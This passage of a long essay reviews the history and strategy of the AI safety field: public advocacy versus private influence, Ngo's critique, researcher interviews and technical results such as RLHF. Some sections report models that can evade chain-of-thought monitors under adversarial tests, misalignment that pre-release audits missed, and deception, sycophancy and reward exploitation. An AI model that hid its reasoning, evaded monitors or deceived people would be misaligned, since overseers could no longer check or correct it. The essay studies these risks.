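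- Companies will tell the public their own story if nobody else does.
- A halt is easier to enforce while one firm makes most of the specialised chips and only a few companies can afford the largest training runs, and neither condition may last.

She also thought that even an ordinary, clumsy law could usefully delay AI. American federal agencies take 3.4 years on average to finish the environmental assessments that certain construction projects need. A similar delay to AI would be very valuable to someone who expects catastrophe within five years.

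Elmore did not blame the early field for waiting, however. She wrote that until 2023 only private influence was tractable, because the public and politicians dismissed the danger as science fiction. If she was right, her essay explains what the field should have done after ChatGPT, but it doesn't support criticism of the earlier years.

How far back the criticism applies also depends on who people expected to build AI. One commenter in the 2023 discussion recalled that in the early 2000s the usual scenario was "some bright guy building AI in his basement", because people thought insight mattered far more than resources. A law would hardly affect such a person, and the member who had asked the question agreed that public policy made little sense on that assumption. But by 2016 safety researchers were working inside Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and a lone developer was no longer the obvious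 candidate. A movement that took six years to build could have started then and been ready when ChatGPT was released.

*The AI safety movement needs normies*, an April 2026 article in Transformer, argued that the field's preference for working behind closed doors had left a vacuum that industry lobbyists and populist politicians were now filling. Leading the Future, a network of political committees backed by investors and AI executives, had reported raising more than $75 million and claimed $140 million. This is roughly what Elmore had predicted. But an earlier campaign might not have prevented it, because an industry with so much at stake would probably have paid for lobbyists anyway, and might have hired them sooner if it had faced an organised opponent.

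### Inside game and outside game

People who play an inside game seek influence through private access to decision-makers, while those who play an outside game put public pressure on them. Elmore borrowed the distinction from animal advocacy, where she thought the two worked well together. The Humane League, for example, persuades food companies to promise better treatment of animals, but it also holds protests. More radical groups might break into a farm at night, take some of the animals and film the rest. A company that faces both has good reason to make a modest promise, because the alternative is worse for its image.

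She said people in AI safety were using only half of these methods, partly because they were technically minded. She thought outside pressure would have made the inside game more effective too. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which tested new models for dangerous abilities, had to worry that companies would refuse it access. She suggested that if the public were angry enough, the companies might beg ARC to evaluate their models.

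A stronger claim than neglect is that relying on private access discouraged people from campaigning publicly. Elmore described how this could happen. Since April 2023, people had often told her they feared that campaigners would upset the AI companies, which would then stop cooperating with everyone else in the field, or that inexperienced activists would damage relationships in Washington. She also thought that people who depended on the companies for salaries or access had become too ready to accept the companies' view of the problem. To most outsiders, someone who helps build a dangerous technology in order to make it safe looks insincere.

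Richard Ngo reached a similar conclusion from inside the industry. In *What just happened?*, a 2026 series of posts on the history of AI alignment, he described a community unwilling to challenge powerful institutions. His clearest example was how little it had criticized the AI companies until recently. He found very few discussions of the subject from before ChatGPT. He also thought people with no connection to OpenAI were mostly too scared to oppose it.

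The best-documented case of the inside game is Open Philanthropy's $30 million grant to OpenAI in 2017, which came with a seat on OpenAI's board for Karnofsky, by then at Open Philanthropy. OpenAI's backers had pledged $1 billion, but Ngo cited a press report that it received only about $133 million in donations, which would make the grant more than a fifth of the total. Open Philanthropy disclosed at the time that two OpenAI researchers, Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, were its technical advisers and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister. These financial and personal ties would have made it hard for the field's largest donor to pay for a public campaign against OpenAI, though they don't prove that anyone kept quiet about the company to protect a friend or a board seat.

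Crowding out cannot explain the earlier years, though. In 2011 the Singularity Institute had no need to protect access to large AI companies, yet its plan still left out legislation and officials. The argument fits the period from about 2016, when the field had moved into the industry, much better than the period when the technical strategy took shape.

Some people also doubt that the two games help each other. One commenter thought radical environmentalism had backfired, at least where the public already cared about the environment. Another pointed out that researchers, investors and governments already knew about the safety problem, and asked what the field would gain by involving the wider public, since campaigns tend to oversimplify. That was a reasonable question after ChatGPT made AI famous, but it is a poor defence of the field's approach before then, when most researchers, investors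 and governments knew little about the problem.

A more direct defence of the inside game came from a reader of Ngo's series, who thought the world was better off with Anthropic in it. The reader argued that Anthropic was a leading company deeply worried about an AI takeover, that it had done some good alignment work, and that it would probably support a pause. Ngo replied that such a company can always tell itself that it is too well-intentioned to risk losing ground to its competitors, and so put off making any real sacrifice. It is hard to check in advance whether a company would keep a promise to support a pause.

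### Who is owed a say

Some critics would object to the early strategy even if it had succeeded. Superhuman AI could kill everyone, including people who have never heard of it, and many people believe it is wrong to impose such a risk on others without asking them. Dai made this complaint about MIRI's plan to build a Friendly AI. Elmore wrote that it felt wrong not to warn the public when the field was not on course to solve the problem by itself. In Elmore's view, everyone else currently had to prove that AI companies' systems were dangerous, and she wanted the companies to have to prove that their systems were safe.

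Ngo's version of the argument is more practical. When FAR AI, a safety research non-profit, interviewed him for *Big Picture AI Safety*, he said the field was too "structurally power-seeking" because it tried to raise a lot of money, gain influence in companies and governments, and shape the values of future AI systems, while keeping information secret and recruiting high-school students. He thought some of this was justifiable, but that outsiders can't easily tell a group that seeks power to save the world from one that simply wants power. He recommended that the field earn legitimacy by being open, explaining the risks clearly to the public and being good at its work.

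Transformer extended the argument to who takes part in AI safety. It listed people whom AI already harms, such as women humiliated by sexual deepfakes and content moderators in Nairobi who view traumatic material for a couple of dollars an hour, and noted how few of them belong to the field. Akshyae Singh, who grew up in India and runs a training programme for people who make videos about AI safety, asked how others could design a solution that benefits him without knowing how he feels. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First gave a tactical reason for including such people, saying that those who suffer most will fight hardest.

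This argument applies more strongly to some of the field's activities than to others. A group that plans to build a superhuman AI and let it reshape the world has a very strong duty to ask the public first, whereas a mathematician who publishes a theorem about self-modifying programs puts hardly anyone at risk and needs no more permission than other mathematicians. MIRI was doing mathematical research of this kind while keeping open the possibility of building such an AI. It had also published its warnings, so it had arguably done something to inform the public, though not to ask what the public wanted.

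People who are given a say may also use it in ways the field would dislike. They might decide that the benefits of AI are worth the danger, or that jobs and child safety matter more. Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy who opposes building a popular movement, told Transformer that this worried him. He thinks the field's best assets are its experts' credibility and the public's vague support for regulation, and that a clumsy campaign could ruin both. Popular demands, such as a moratorium on data centres, may be bad policy, and a coalition that took up everybody's concerns might drop extinction risk from its agenda. He admitted that he had no solution to the huge gap in understanding between insiders and everyone else.

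McCoy answered that Congress will pass laws on AI anyway, and that organised groups will determine what those laws contain. If the field stays away, its concerns will be left out. This is a good answer for someone who wants the public as an ally, but anyone who believes people have a right to decide must also accept that they might choose something other than what the field wants.

### Whether people would have listened

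The member who started the 2023 discussion had talked about AI with many people outside the field, and nearly all of them found it almost self-evident that nobody should build a godlike machine. They had seen *The Terminator* and *The Matrix*. The member thought people in the field could have told them that something like those films was really happening and asked for their help, but were too condescending to do so. Singh likewise told Transformer that he could explain the catastrophic risks to his parents, and that specialists make the subject unintelligible because they treat explaining it as an inconvenience.

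Another commenter argued that a simple message might have worked better than the field's usual one, because most people accept that a sufficiently capable AI could be very dangerous. They are much less likely to accept the more exotic ideas that the field's members enjoy discussing, such as those about decision theory or whether a computer could be conscious. Including those ideas would weaken an advocate's case.

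All of this evidence dates from 2023 or later, when AI was in the news every day. Like Grace's conversations with taxi drivers, it shows that people can follow the argument, but not that they would have thought about it for long in 2012, let alone voted on it. Kwa's point that the public cared far more about the economy and health care is still a serious objection for earlier years, and even now extinction comes last among the public's worries about AI in one poll that Transformer cited. People can agree that AI is dangerous without wanting politicians to deal with it first, and a movement needs some people who do want that.

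Some of the reluctance came from distaste for advocacy rather than from evidence about the public. A LessWrong moderator who recommended *Holly Elmore and Rob Miles dialogue on AI safety advocacy* to the site's readers observed that people there tend to share this distaste, and thought much of it was bias. The moderator also believed there were real arguments about advocacy's downsides, including the danger that an advocacy wing would damage the community's habits of careful reasoning.

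Others worried about what would happen if public outreach succeeded. One participant in the 2023 discussion called every new person in the field a liability, because clever or powerful recruits can do the most damage. This person imagined a "nightmare scenario" in which a tenth of the American population suddenly decided that AI mattered more than anything else, and guessed that more than 30,000 of them would be dangerously unpredictable. Favourable conversations with strangers would not reassure someone who thinks this way. It is also a strange position for a field that believes everyone's life is at stake, and it is hard to reconcile with the idea that those people have a right to know.

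### How much power the field had

Ngo's history gives the critics only limited support. He thinks the field was too timid about the companies, but he does not conclude that it should have gone to the government. He counts the field's current efforts to persuade the US government to take advanced AI much more seriously as a mistake. He argues that because politics is so adversarial, most work on AI governance can easily backfire, and even a pause could take a very harmful form. The only political goal he considers reliable is justified trust between the main parties, such as rival companies or the United States and China.

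Ngo faults the early field mainly for courting the wrong people. Around the time of *Superintelligence*, it sought the support of prestigious scientists and Silicon Valley investors, assuming that people who had built impressive companies would make capable allies. Elon Musk and Sam Altman were among those who responded, and they founded OpenAI. Altman had written to Musk that humanity almost certainly could not be stopped from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to get there first. Ngo regards this as a typical case of treating an outcome as inevitable and then helping to bring it about. He makes a related criticism of alignment research that advanced capabilities.

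In the comments, Dai objected that Ngo had made too little of how bad people are at strategy in general, MIRI included. Ngo answered that MIRI's plan would at least have failed gracefully, because its first step was to understand the theory. Another commenter noticed a tension in the retrospective. Ngo wanted the field to be more careful about alerting the public, academia, industry and governments, but he also wanted it to seek less power because outsiders would notice and resent it. Informing people openly, as he advised in the FAR AI interview, would reduce the resentment but could also alert governments and investors.

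A third commenter doubted that the field had made avoidable mistakes. They argued that drawing attention to the importance of advanced AI will always cause some people to race towards it, either because they don't believe the warnings or because they think they should win the race themselves. On this view, OpenAI was a predictable result of telling anyone, and an earlier and louder campaign would have inspired more companies like it. Supporters of such a campaign would have to show that it would also have created enough political pressure to restrain those companies.

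One reader summed up Ngo's view as the claim that people do wrong because they underestimate their own power. Another reader, responding to Ngo, argued that one must first rule out the simpler explanation that too few people agreed with the field for it to win. If safety advocates need half of a company's staff to win a dispute and have only 5%, they should spend their time recruiting. If they are close to half, they could ask colleagues to sign a pledge that takes effect only once enough people have signed, so that nobody has to take the risk alone.

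The response lists six struggles over the direction of OpenAI, from Musk's departure in 2018 to the company's attempt to free itself from its non-profit parent. By the writer's count, the side that cared about safety won only the first and the last. During the last, former employees, Nobel laureates and advocacy groups kept up the pressure while the attorneys general of California and Delaware examined the plan. In the resulting compromise, the non-profit gave up direct management but kept a special right to impose its will on safety and security. This is the kind of result Elmore's theory predicts, since insiders had lost most of the earlier struggles without such help, though one partial victory can't establish a rule.

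The writer also disagreed with Ngo about the government. Anthropic had hoped that its voluntary safety rules would lead other companies to adopt similar ones. OpenAI and Google DeepMind did adopt weaker versions, but the example had little effect on xAI, Musk's later company. The writer saw no obvious way to deal with such a company without government, and concluded that preventing catastrophe would take far more political power than the field has. This strengthens the case for having started early, if the field could have built that power. It also makes the early field's failure to build it look less like a simple oversight.

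### What the field's own researchers named

FAR AI's interviews are the closest thing to a survey of specialists on what the field got wrong. Euan McLean asked 17 people a standard set of questions, including whether the AI safety community had made any big mistakes. The interviewees included Ngo and Elmore, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, and the academics David Krueger and Gillian Hadfield. The table shows how many raised each theme.

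| Mistake | People who named it |
|---|---|
| Too much abstract theory and too little evidence | 9 |
| Too insular | 8 |
| Poor communication with the wider world | 6 |
| Helping to bring about OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind | 5 |
| Too little independent thinking | 4 |
| Too close to the leading AI companies | 3 |
| Advocating a pause in AI development | 3 |
| Neglecting public outreach and policy | 3 |

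*Big Picture AI Safety* found no consensus. Only three people said that the field had underestimated the public and legislation, and three people, possibly including some of the same ones, thought campaigning for a pause was a mistake. Several complaints about communication were that campaigners sounded too extreme, while Krueger thought the field was too afraid of dramatic language. Jamie Bernardi blamed the neglect of policy on a general mistrust of governments and too little faith in people's ability to coordinate. Elmore suspected that researchers wanted the solution to be technical because they enjoyed technical work.

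Transformer later cited the interviews as a sign that insiders recognised the problem of insularity. But most of the eight people who called the field insular were talking about its distance from AI ethics, universities and the social sciences, or its off-putting jargon. The field could fix these problems without campaigning in public or meeting legislators.

The low count for neglect of the public is not strong evidence against the critics either. McLean did not raise every theme with every person, so each figure is a minimum. He chose people partly for seniority and partly because he could reach them. Nobody from MIRI was available, although much of the others' criticism was about MIRI's choices. Everyone he asked had also stayed in the field, so the sample would not include people who wanted to campaign in 2012 and left because nobody was interested.

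Daniel Filan, another of the 17, was concerned that safety researchers were so close to the companies. But he thought a movement needs some balance between the inside and outside game, and found it hard to say which one brings about change.

### Groundwork and hindsight

One participant in the 2023 discussion rejected its premise, arguing that public communication had gone very well since ChatGPT and that twenty years of groundwork were the obvious reason. The Center for AI Safety had found credible, mainstream people to sign its warning, nearly every major Western newspaper had published sympathetic articles, and the British government was putting millions into safety research. All this had come soon after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been a prominent supporter of effective altruism. In this participant's view, the field had failed only by the standard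 of people like Yudkowsky, who thought that only strict international treaties would be enough, which most of the community did not believe.

Others in the discussion agreed that a group of eccentrics with modest social skills had done astonishingly well. One noted that the head of RAND, a research institute with close ties to the US military, had once worked at FHI. A former FHI researcher believed that some people discussing AI at the United Nations had more sensible ideas because their colleagues had read *The Precipice*.

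The two sides partly judge the field by different goals. In 2023 it succeeded in getting respectable people to take the danger seriously, but by the middle of that year it had achieved very little in binding law. The argument that earlier work laid the groundwork for this success also partly supports the critics, because if a few books, articles and well-placed officials achieved so much, a larger effort might have achieved more. The release of ChatGPT could also explain the sudden attention, so it is hard to say how much credit the earlier work deserves.

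The other main reply was that the question suffered from hindsight bias. In 2010, events could have gone many different ways, and the field could easily have prepared for the wrong one. The member who had asked the question agreed completely, and edited the post to say that it was not meant to blame anyone. Hindsight bias is a good answer to the claim that the field should have foreseen a chatbot in November 2022. It is a weaker answer to the claim that the field should have prepared in case public interest changed suddenly, since the reason for such preparation is that no one knows what will happen.

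At least a few people had thought of such insurance beforehand. The former FHI researcher recalled an early project there on "robust communication", which was meant to test ways of explaining existential risks to the public and to develop descriptions of future problems that people would not dismiss. The project made no progress because FHI had nobody to work on it.

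## What the technical work produced

People in the field mostly did technical research, so the defence of its priorities depends heavily on what that research achieved. That work could have made AI systems safer, or given companies and governments evidence to act on. It could also have done harm by making AI more capable sooner.

### The early mathematics

MIRI's mathematics has had little visible effect on the AI systems people now use, and MIRI had lost confidence in it by 2020. But MIRI had never promised quick applications. According to *What just happened?*, Nate Soares said in 2015 that the guiding question was what researchers would still be unable to solve "even if the challenge were far simpler". In a 2018 piece, Yudkowsky warned readers against linking the research directly to possible uses. A lack of applications is therefore weaker evidence of failure than it would be for an engineering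 project, but people who chose technical work because the danger was urgent still needed usable results at some point.

Ngo still has hopes for this kind of theory. He thinks both MIRI and Paul Christiano treated a deep understanding of intelligence as useful mainly for building a safe AI from scratch. It might also help people align neural networks that others have built without it, although nobody has yet shown this in practice.

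### Training away known faults

Experiments on neural networks have produced results that are easier to check. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) tested whether AI agents could do some of this research themselves. Chen, Wen and Kirchner, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, chose ten faults, including deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and compliance with disguised harmful requests. For each fault they picked a small, freely available model with 2 to 7 billion parameters (the numbers a neural network adjusts as it learns).

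Five agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 then worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods and tested them. Each attempt used about half an hour of training on one chip. Another copy of Claude read their code and rejected any method that copied answers from a stronger model or used the test questions.

Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score each method closed:

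gap closed = (new score − old score) / (1 − old score).

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap to 1.0. The overall score was the geometric mean across three to five benchmarks, so a method scored zero if it left even one of them unimproved.

Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For each of the ten faults, the top method also improved the model's score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers selected for further tests still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger.

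The comparison with human researchers overstates the agents' advantage. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap and the humans closed 20%, but the agents' figure averages the final results of several runs, while the humans' figure averages all their proposals. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The 28 human researchers also had up to eight hours each and could not test and revise their ideas, whereas the agents' winning method was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

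Instruction-following also got worse under all ten winning methods, by between 9.5 and 12 points for five of them. These falls were within the margin of error for each fault taken alone, but the consistent direction is suspicious. The researchers rejected methods that clearly damaged a model's general abilities, but their check could miss a fall of more than ten points in instruction-following. Getting a model to do what people ask is part of alignment too, so some of the fixes may have traded one kind of alignment for another.

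Chen and colleagues also gave Claude Sonnet 5 the harder task of correcting an early version of a stronger model, Opus 4.8. In about 60 hours, Sonnet tried more than 50 sets of training data. The best set, with only about 2,400 examples, closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. However, the researchers judged the result with the same automated audit whose score Sonnet was trying to improve, and they did not test whether the improvement would survive further training on other tasks.

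These results are good evidence that technical research can reduce faults people can already measure. They are much weaker evidence that it can reduce rare or unknown faults, for which no benchmark exists. One reply to Ngo's series adds that companies have their own reasons to fix faults everyone can see, so fixing them slightly sooner may achieve little. Companies are most likely to neglect the problems Dai calls illegible.

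It is also unclear how much credit belongs to the field's work before 2022. The agents benefited from earlier research. When Chen and colleagues removed the literature review from a run on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 29.4% to 20.7%, though they tried this only once. But the technique that nearly all the agents used on sycophancy dates from 2023, and many of the benchmarks are even newer.

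### Losing sight of a model's reasoning

Recent models often work through a problem in writing, called the chain of thought, before they answer. A person or another AI can read this text for signs that the model is planning to deceive someone or break a rule. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it warned that such monitoring had become much harder. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model's documentation, which reports significantly lower monitorability than in GPT-5.6 Sol for most output lengths.

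OpenAI reported in its safety overview that models like Astra could evade its monitors under adversarial conditions, a finding that came largely from tests in which researchers told the model to do so. The company had seen no sign of Astra hiding its reasoning in ordinary, unrelated text, and thought the risk might be mostly limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to break security and safety restrictions. Its measured behaviour had therefore improved, but monitoring, one of the main ways of checking that behaviour, had become less reliable.

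Technical researchers had anticipated this weakness. Gizmodo reported that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and several colleagues had put their names to a 2025 paper that called the chain of thought a valuable but "fragile" way to monitor AI agents. Identifying the safeguard did not give researchers the power to preserve it, even though some of them held senior positions at the company.

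### From a test to a rule

The Astra case also shows how technical work can help governance. Fortune (2026) reported that several safety experts were alarmed by OpenAI's use of looped Transformers, which pass data through the same layers repeatedly. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI who now runs the forecasting group AI Futures Project, urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard for monitorability.

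The early field often lacked specific demands like this one. Kokotajlo could make it because researchers had found a property worth protecting and ways to measure it. A standard would need tests that every company could run and whose results outsiders could compare, and alignment researchers are the obvious people to design them. According to The Stack, being able to observe how a model behaves already matters under some regulatory regimes.

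Tests also informed the terms of Astra's release. eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the model had reached OpenAI's highest classification for cybersecurity capability. OpenAI first released it to selected customers and promised additional monitoring of its chain of thought. But OpenAI alone had run the monitorability tests, judged the results and decided to go ahead. Technical evidence can inform such a decision, but it takes a law or a contract to make that evidence binding.

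Tests can also miss dangerous behaviour. After cybersecurity incidents involving its models, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had not revealed misalignment that severe. It has since added tests for the same behaviour, including a hacking exercise that a model can solve only by going beyond the permitted targets. These tests will help with similar incidents, but Anthropic could find no single root cause and still considers it difficult to identify the most worrying behaviour before release.

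Suppose one new model in ten has a severe hidden fault, and an audit catches half of these faults and never raises a false alarm. Passing the audit lowers a model's chance of having the fault from 10% to about 5% (0.05 divided by 0.95), which is only a modest reason to release it. Failing is an excellent reason to hold a model back, because every model that fails has the fault.

### How human feedback trains a model

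The early field's most influential technical product was probably reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, used it to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into a more obedient model called InstructGPT. They followed three steps:

1. About 40 contractors wrote good answers to sample requests, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This step alone is supervised fine-tuning.
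2. The contractors ranked several of the model's answers to the same request. The researchers then trained a second network, the reward model, to predict which answers people would prefer.
3. The language model wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and further training made high-scoring answers more likely.

In the second step, the difference between two scores represents the natural logarithm of the odds that a person will prefer one answer to the other. If answer A scores r_A and answer B scores r_B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is

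1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)).

If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the chance that people prefer the higher-scored answer is 73%, and with a two-point lead it is 88%. The third step, reinforcement learning, includes a penalty for drifting from the supervised model. Without it, the language model could learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes and produce answers that score well but that people dislike.

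InstructGPT made up information about half as often as GPT-3 (21% against 41%) on tasks where the answer should have come only from the supplied text. When told to be respectful, it produced about 25% fewer toxic answers than GPT-3, but this advantage disappeared without the instruction. When told to be toxic, it was much more toxic than GPT-3. The training had mainly made the model better at following instructions, which is an advance in alignment but also something a company needs to sell a chatbot.

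### Ngo's charge against alignment researchers

In "Pragmatism and Pessimization", an August 2026 instalment of *What just happened?*, Ngo argues that alignment researchers played a major part in advancing AI over the previous decade, and that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning as a result.

Ngo's account begins with GPT-3. Dario Amodei, lead author of "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", pushed OpenAI to build much larger language models, partly because he thought alignment researchers needed capable models to study. Christiano, Geoffrey Irving and Jan Leike, who had each proposed ways for people to supervise AI more capable than themselves, worked on RLHF, which led to InstructGPT. Ouyang and colleagues support this part of the account in their InstructGPT paper, where they describe the work as a joint project of OpenAI's alignment team.

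According to Ngo, ChatGPT's direct predecessor was WebGPT, a model that could search the internet. John Schulman, who led that work, persuaded several safety-minded researchers to join him by arguing that a model able to look things up would be more honest. Someone who was on the team around that time described ChatGPT to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web".

Safety researchers at other labs also worked on language models. Irving moved to DeepMind, where he helped start its first large language model and then led development of a chatbot trained with RLHF. Anthropic's first paper presented building a general language assistant as a way to study alignment.

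Ngo joined OpenAI in 2021, so he saw some of this himself, but his account of GPT-3 relies on other people's recollections and on books by the journalists Karen Hao and Sebastian Mallaby. Christiano told Ngo that he had not supported scaling up GPT-2, and Ngo understands that Christiano opposed Amodei's strategy inside OpenAI. Ngo argues that people who tend to produce the opposite of what they intend, a pattern he calls pessimization, should not be trusted with great power. He does not claim to know that faster progress was bad for the world.

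### Christiano's defence and the InstructGPT comparison

Christiano stands by his work on RLHF. He saw it as a necessary first step towards harder methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers they could not evaluate alone. He argued that researchers learn more from building the simple version and watching it fail than from guessing how it would fail. Ngo replies that the harder methods mostly never followed. Chen and colleagues still class supervising more capable AI as a task that is hard to measure, which is partly why they studied simpler faults.

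Christiano also doubts that RLHF was important to ChatGPT's success. He thinks the effect would have been "very similar" if OpenAI had trained ChatGPT only to imitate good conversations. It was free and easy to use, and most people had not noticed how far language models had come since GPT-3.

To rebut this, Ngo cites OpenAI's finding that people preferred InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters to a model with 175 billion. He adds in brackets that the larger model had received supervised fine-tuning. If that were right, RLHF would have enabled a model to beat one about a hundred times its size that was trained by imitation alone. But Ngo misread the chart. The larger model that lost was plain GPT-3, without supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model was the baseline against which the researchers compared all the others. The table shows what each comparison can isolate.

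| Comparison | What differs between the models | People's preference |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (1.3 billion) and plain GPT-3 (175 billion) | Size, and all the training on human examples and rankings | InstructGPT |
| InstructGPT (175 billion) and plain GPT-3 (175 billion) | All the training on human examples and rankings | InstructGPT, 85% of the time |
| InstructGPT and the supervised model (175 billion) | Mainly the rankings and reinforcement learning | InstructGPT, 73.4% of the time |

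The famous comparison therefore shows that training on human judgements can matter more than size when the task is to follow instructions, but it cannot show whether RLHF was much better than imitation, which is what Ngo and Christiano disagree about. The last row is more relevant and still gives Ngo some support, because people chose InstructGPT's answer almost three times out of four, and 50% would mean no difference.

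Beth Barnes, another alignment researcher, suggested to Ngo that the result he cited was inflated because the model was trained to please the same contractors who judged it. Ouyang and colleagues had partly tested for this by hiring new contractors who had supplied none of the training data. These contractors preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, but they came from the same agencies as the original group, so both groups may have shared tastes that the wider public lacks.

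The 73.4% figure does not show how popular ChatGPT would have been without RLHF. The supervised model was trained on only about 13,000 requests, and a company relying on imitation could have collected more and better examples. Ngo also points to Sydney, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which he says was trained without RLHF and gave fairly unhinged answers. Sydney fits his view, but it is a single product and may have differed from ChatGPT in other ways.

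### How much faster AI progressed

Christiano guessed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 sped up AI progress in those years by a few tenths of a percent, bringing powerful AI perhaps a few days closer. He considered this a large effect for one person but a small harm, because few people in 2018 were doing work on AI risk that would have benefited from an extra week.

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought Christiano was underestimating the damage. Early in 2023 he estimated that ChatGPT alone was worth about $10 billion of extra investment in AI, mostly because of RLHF. He put total investment that year at $200 billion to $500 billion, so the increase would be 2% to 5%. Christiano was willing to accept an increase of that size and guessed that it might bring advanced AI one or two weeks closer. Habryka replied that this money would go more directly into building general AI than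 most investment does, so he expected its effect to be several times larger. All of these numbers are guesses, and they leave out the effect of a race between companies, which Habryka thought ChatGPT might have started.

Christiano's other main argument was that somebody else would soon have developed RLHF anyway. Ngo's best reply is that this would most likely have been another alignment researcher, at DeepMind or Anthropic, who could have given the same justification. If they had all held back, the delay might have been much longer than any of them expected from holding back alone. Christiano's argument also reduces the credit he can claim, because if RLHF was coming soon anyway, his work gave the field only a little extra time to learn from it.

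The two also disagree about whether delay would have helped. Christiano argued that without RLHF people would have underestimated AI for longer, and progress would have been more abrupt once they realised their mistake. Ngo finds this kind of reasoning too convenient. He noticed that safety researchers used it to defend faster progress in algorithms, investment and public understanding, each time assuming that something else would limit AI later. But each input they sped up left fewer others to slow AI down.

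### Inside and outside the companies

Ngo's charge applies mainly to researchers inside companies, who had large models to work with and employers who could turn a good method into a product. Working there also made their safety research more useful, because a company can apply it to the systems people use. A mathematician at MIRI had much less opportunity to contribute to a product or to get safety research applied to one.

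Some outsiders also withheld results. MIRI made its research secret by default because it worried about advancing AI capabilities. A member of Alignment of Complex Systems, a research group in Prague, told Ngo that at a retreat in early 2023 the group had discussed why language models were bad at acting as agents and how to improve them. The group published none of it and went back to theory. It then had trouble keeping staff and raising money, and the member pointed out that researchers get no credit for choosing not to publish or pursue such work.

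This makes it hard to measure how much outside research helped or hurt, and it also gave ambitious researchers another reason to choose to work at a company. Irving later left the industry for the British government's AI Security Institute. He explained that technical safety work inside companies both improves safety and speeds up AI. He thought the arguments for doing it were often correct, but had found them "uneasy to live in day to day".

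## What early public engagement achieved before ChatGPT

People who say the early field neglected the public assume that campaigning could have worked. A few people campaigned before 2022, mostly on a small scale, and their results give some idea of what a larger effort might have achieved. These results also raise a worry similar to Ngo's about alignment research, because some people who heard that AI could become dangerously powerful responded by building it.

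### Joy's call for restraint

The first famous attempt came from Bill Joy, then chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000) warned that robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology could produce machines or organisms that copy themselves out of control. He wanted people to "relinquish" the most dangerous of these technologies, even if that meant not pursuing certain kinds of knowledge.

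For enforcement, Joy wanted inspections similar to those for biological weapons, but on a far larger scale and covering commercial work. Companies would have to reveal more about their work, presumably in return for new protection of their intellectual property. Scientists would follow a strict ethical code, like doctors, and report those who broke it. But biological weapons were a poor model, because the 1972 convention against them has no inspectors and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after signing it.

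The essay caused a stir. According to Dixon, in *Manifest Technology*, it made Joy the "front man on this issue", and he followed it with more articles and talks. Technology enthusiasts were hostile. *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future* (2000), first published on Extropy.org, called his ideas about relinquishment unrealistic and accused him of ignoring earlier thinking on the subject.

No government adopted relinquishment. In 2003 the US Congress passed the 21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act, which authorised about $3.7 billion for one of the technologies Joy wanted to restrain. The act also required officials to consider ethical concerns, including the use of nanotechnology to develop AI "which exceeds human capacity". This clause did not restrict anyone, but it meant that American law mentioned superhuman AI three years before Yudkowsky circulated his draft on strategy.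 It is unclear whether Joy had any influence on its inclusion.

Joy believed that individuals would soon need only knowledge to use these technologies, without large facilities or rare materials. If he was right, relinquishment would also be harder to carry out, because it would need everyone's cooperation. Yudkowsky dismissed strategies with that requirement.

### The Singularity Summits

The Singularity Institute aimed its Summits at a much narrower audience. Forbes (2009) reported that more than 800 people attended that year's Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. The speakers included the inventor Ray Kurzweil, David Chalmers and Peter Thiel.

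The audience did not necessarily leave feeling cautious. On a panel that The New Atlantis described, Thiel said that once he had found out about the Singularity, the point at which machines surpass human intelligence, it was natural to get on board and "save the world". But according to Hodson, in *DeepMind and Google*, Thiel, one of the institute's main donors, also said in a talk there that his biggest fear was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive.

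### The publicity of 2014 and 2015

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* reached far more people. He wanted readers to accept that controlling a superhuman AI was a serious and unsolved problem, and some very influential people did. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended the book on Twitter and said AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, praised it in early 2015 in two blog posts called *Machine intelligence*. He described superhuman AI as probably the greatest threat to humanity's survival and argued that governments should regulate its development.

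In January 2015 FLI brought AI researchers from universities and companies to Puerto Rico to meet people worried about the long-term risks. The organisers kept journalists out. An open letter from FLI that month called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial", but did not ask governments to restrict anything. Thousands of people signed it, including DeepMind's founders.

Musk gave FLI $10 million for such research within days, and by that summer FLI had awarded about $7 million to 37 research teams. Musk's gift was nearly six times what Farquhar counted as the whole field's spending in 2014. The most successful outreach of the period therefore mainly raised money for research. This suggests that engagement and technical work competed less than the dispute over priorities implies, since a few months of publicity raised money that MIRI could not have raised by proving theorems. But because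 the campaigners used their brief public attention to ask for research, nobody learned how governments would have responded to a demand for laws.

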